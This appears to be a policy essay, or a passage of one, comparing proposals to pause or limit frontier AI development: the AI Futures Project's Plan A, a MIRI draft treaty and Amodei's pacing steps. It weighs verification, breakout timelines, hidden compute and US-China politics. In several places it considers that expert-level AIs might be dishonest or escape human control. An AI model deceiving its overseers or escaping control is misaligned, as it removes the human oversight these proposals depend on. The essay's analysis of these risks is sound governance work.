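If a government broke the treaty, the other members would apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then use whatever means they had to disrupt its project. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips and could also face sanctions or sabotage. The restrictions would end only when the danger had passed. Signs of this might include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

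Scher and colleagues are frank about the costs:

- The world would forgo some useful AI, and companies and investors would lose money.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Governments could abuse their new powers over data centres and researchers. The authors think this is less dangerous than the present course, on which they expect ten people or fewer to control the first superintelligence.

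They also accept that letting people keep their chips makes a breakout faster. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI they already use.

### How the designs differ

| | Plan A | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The capability of the best models, under a rising ceiling and then a pause at expert level | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research |
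| For how long | About ten years in the scenario, including a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
| Who decides | Each government regulates its own companies, and the others check | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| What happens to the American lead | Other countries catch up in capability, but the United States keeps more compute than China | The United States gives it up |
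| What follows a breach | If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the newer data centres | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The biggest disagreement is over whether expert-level AI would help people make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but that a billion honest AIs thinking a hundred times faster might do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AIs able to do this work may not be honest or controllable, and call relying on them "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

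Plan A concedes that a halt might be the better choice. It favors its own proposal because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse within about a decade, after which the race would resume with less safety research done. An early halt would look safer if an agreement could last for 30 years, because it never brings AI so close to superintelligence. Plan A would make better use of an agreement that could last only ten years, provided the expert-level AIs did not escape control.

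### Lighter proposals

According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July 2026. They asked the American government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI research. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three steps:

1. AI companies admit outside evaluators.
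2. The companies coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Countries cooperate on it.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

A company can admit evaluators without waiting for a treaty. Evaluators could learn what the company was building much sooner than a foreign spy could, which would help if competitors also learned of it. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and evaluators in San Francisco cannot see what developers in Hangzhou are doing. The third step would have to deal with that and would raise most of the questions that the two longer designs address.

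The AI Futures Project has also moved towards starting at home. In August it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then seek an international agreement. Hamamoto lists four options:

- a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable;
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%;
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
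- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce.

The last two closely resemble rules that Gan tested in a simulation, which made the leading country safer there but raised the risk for the world. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because there would be fewer advanced models to copy and fewer methods to leak. Gan's simulation already includes this effect, though, and the follower still gained on the leader. Without a measurement of how much China learns from American companies, it is hard to know how long Washington could safely wait for Beijing to join.

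### The American lead and Chinese suspicion

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Washington would lose something it values, mainly the chance to extend its lead, since companies could keep running their existing models. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs this loss, and that the risk from a race is higher than that. This argument is persuasive if racing does carry a risk of that size, but it will not persuade a government that puts the risk at 0.1%.

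Kokotajlo also argues that many Americans would have reason to want a deal even if they expected the United States to win the race. A president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but superintelligence would be extremely useful in a domestic struggle for power. This argument should appeal more to voters and Congress than to the president and company heads who would hold the power.

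One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the politics could work. The reader argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the AI companies, while one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. This seems too simple, since a government could be worried enough to want limits without being ready to nationalise an industry. But the scenario does depend on American leaders seeing the danger clearly and acting on it.

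Beijing might regard any limit as containment. Astral Codex Ten predicts that China would accept Plan A because China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. That prediction depends on Chinese leaders agreeing that they are losing. They might also object to the terms, which, according to Hamamoto, would give the United States 35% of compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. China would then have 57% as much as the United States, slightly less than the 60% ratio for battleships that Japan accepted in 1922 and later rejected. The shared ceiling on capability would soften this, because China would have fewer AIs than the United States but equally capable ones.

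The MIRI draft would instead give China the same authority as the United States, including an equal veto. Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a training run in California. That would be hard to describe as containment, but the US Congress might find it even harder to accept than losing the American lead. Friedman raised the same difficulty about Plan A, that terms which reassure one government may alarm the other.

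Amodei's first step avoids both objections because it doesn't require either country to give anything up. It also doesn't include a promise by either government to restrain itself.

### Policing research

Research needs little equipment, but Scher and colleagues think a research ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to push general AI forward. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check the methods used in medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done banned research. These checks might miss a developer who saved a discovery for a breakout, and a single large discovery could be enough for one. By one estimate in the draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

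Plan A makes research public, so outsiders can object to a dangerous method and the governments can agree to ban it. It would also slow the search for better algorithms and rely more on extra compute, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot withdraw an algorithm once it has spread.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publishing AI research would defeat the agreement's purpose. He wrote that almost all the advances behind modern AI spread because researchers shared them freely. If somebody published a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, he argued, limits on large data centres would no longer help. He would let only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, and would keep Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories at all times.

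One reply was that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another was that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other's knowledge. This is a weakness in any plan based on secrecy, but publishing the method would hardly be better, because then everyone could use it. Neither proposed agreement deals well with a sudden breakthrough of this kind. Evaluators might see one coming, but only at companies that let them in.

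### The cost of delay

Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons not to delay advanced AI for too long. A deal may fall apart if it goes on too long, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A longer delay also gives people with hidden chips more time to produce something dangerous. Chips and algorithms will eventually improve enough for a university to train a dangerous AI. And during the delay, the world goes without whatever help AI could give against nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. For these reasons, Alexander thinks a delay should last decades at most.

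People would also wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Plan A replies that even its slow world would change faster than most people expect a fast one to. In its scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and the government pays every American adult a dividend from fees on compute and robots. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that such growth is realistic. He may be right, and ordinary growth would leave much less money to win over the people and governments who lose from the deal.

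The MIRI draft would mean giving up more, because it stops general AI well below expert level. Scher and colleagues note that existing models would remain available and that the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, unless a member of the council vetoed them. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it could be too short if alignment proves very hard. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even AI frozen at today's level would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did, which unintentionally supports Scher and colleagues' case.

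Kokotajlo told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare" (*First look*, 2026). That is true of all these proposals, but only if governments and researchers use the time. The supplement that Hamamoto cites estimates that safety researchers would have 100 billion H100-years of compute under Plan A and 500,000 in a race. If either figure is roughly right, how well people can use AI for safety research matters as much as the length of the delay.

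### Can a five-year pause hold?

Plan A's pause would begin at the point where a breach could succeed fastest. In the authors' racing scenario, AI goes from expert level in late 2030 to superintelligence in early 2031. A government that broke the agreement in 2037 would start at expert level and probably have far more compute, so its rivals might have only a few months to respond.

Gan's model suggests that the threat of resuming the race could not protect Plan A's five-year pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that the number of expert-level AIs in the scenario doubles once or twice a year. If compute grows at the same rate, restraint in Gan's example can hold for 18.9 months with two doublings a year. It holds for 10.9 months with four doublings, and extending that pattern to one doubling gives about three years. Gan also gives the leader a six-month head start, whereas several developers in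 Plan A would be almost level.

The proposal relies on destroying data centres instead. By its figures, the world's compute grows from the equivalent of about 280 million H100s at the start of the deal to 60 billion in 2034. Destroying everything built since the deal would then remove more than 99% of the total and return the race to roughly where it stood in 2029. A cheat would lose most of its compute at once, and its rivals would not have to catch up.

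This could work, but a president who carried out the threat to destroy American data centres would wreck the American economy. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario, AIs and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035, measured by economic value. The president might give the order because of a false alarm, and a rival might bet that the president would hesitate to give it. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if faster progress has large benefits and both verification and destruction are reliable.

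Secret projects are a separate problem. If 0.5% of the original chips remain hidden, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s. By 2034 they would make up 0.002% of the world's compute, so a hidden project would fall further behind while the open ones advanced. Once the open projects paused, it could start to catch up, using everything they had published. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with even 1.5% of the original compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A project that began in 2029 would therefore need until some time after 2039, which leaves little margin before the planned restart in 2040 and none if the pause has to continue. In the scenario, better lie detectors and monitoring have ruled out hidden projects by then.

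Lifland puts the chance that the deal dissolves or is badly weakened within five years at roughly 35 to 40%, with a wide margin of error. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years without being badly weakened. He hopes that better AI would help stabilise the deal, but admits that it could also destabilise it.

On these figures, a five-year pause would probably outlast the response window unless the governments also stopped adding compute. One participant in the discussion of the announcement prefers a version of Plan A that tightly restricts the supply of compute from the start, and guesses that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Restricting compute this way would give the parties more time to respond to a breach and leave them less compute to destroy. It would also slow growth, shrink the dividends and leave far fewer AIs working on alignment,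 so the parties would have less safety research if the deal collapsed anyway.
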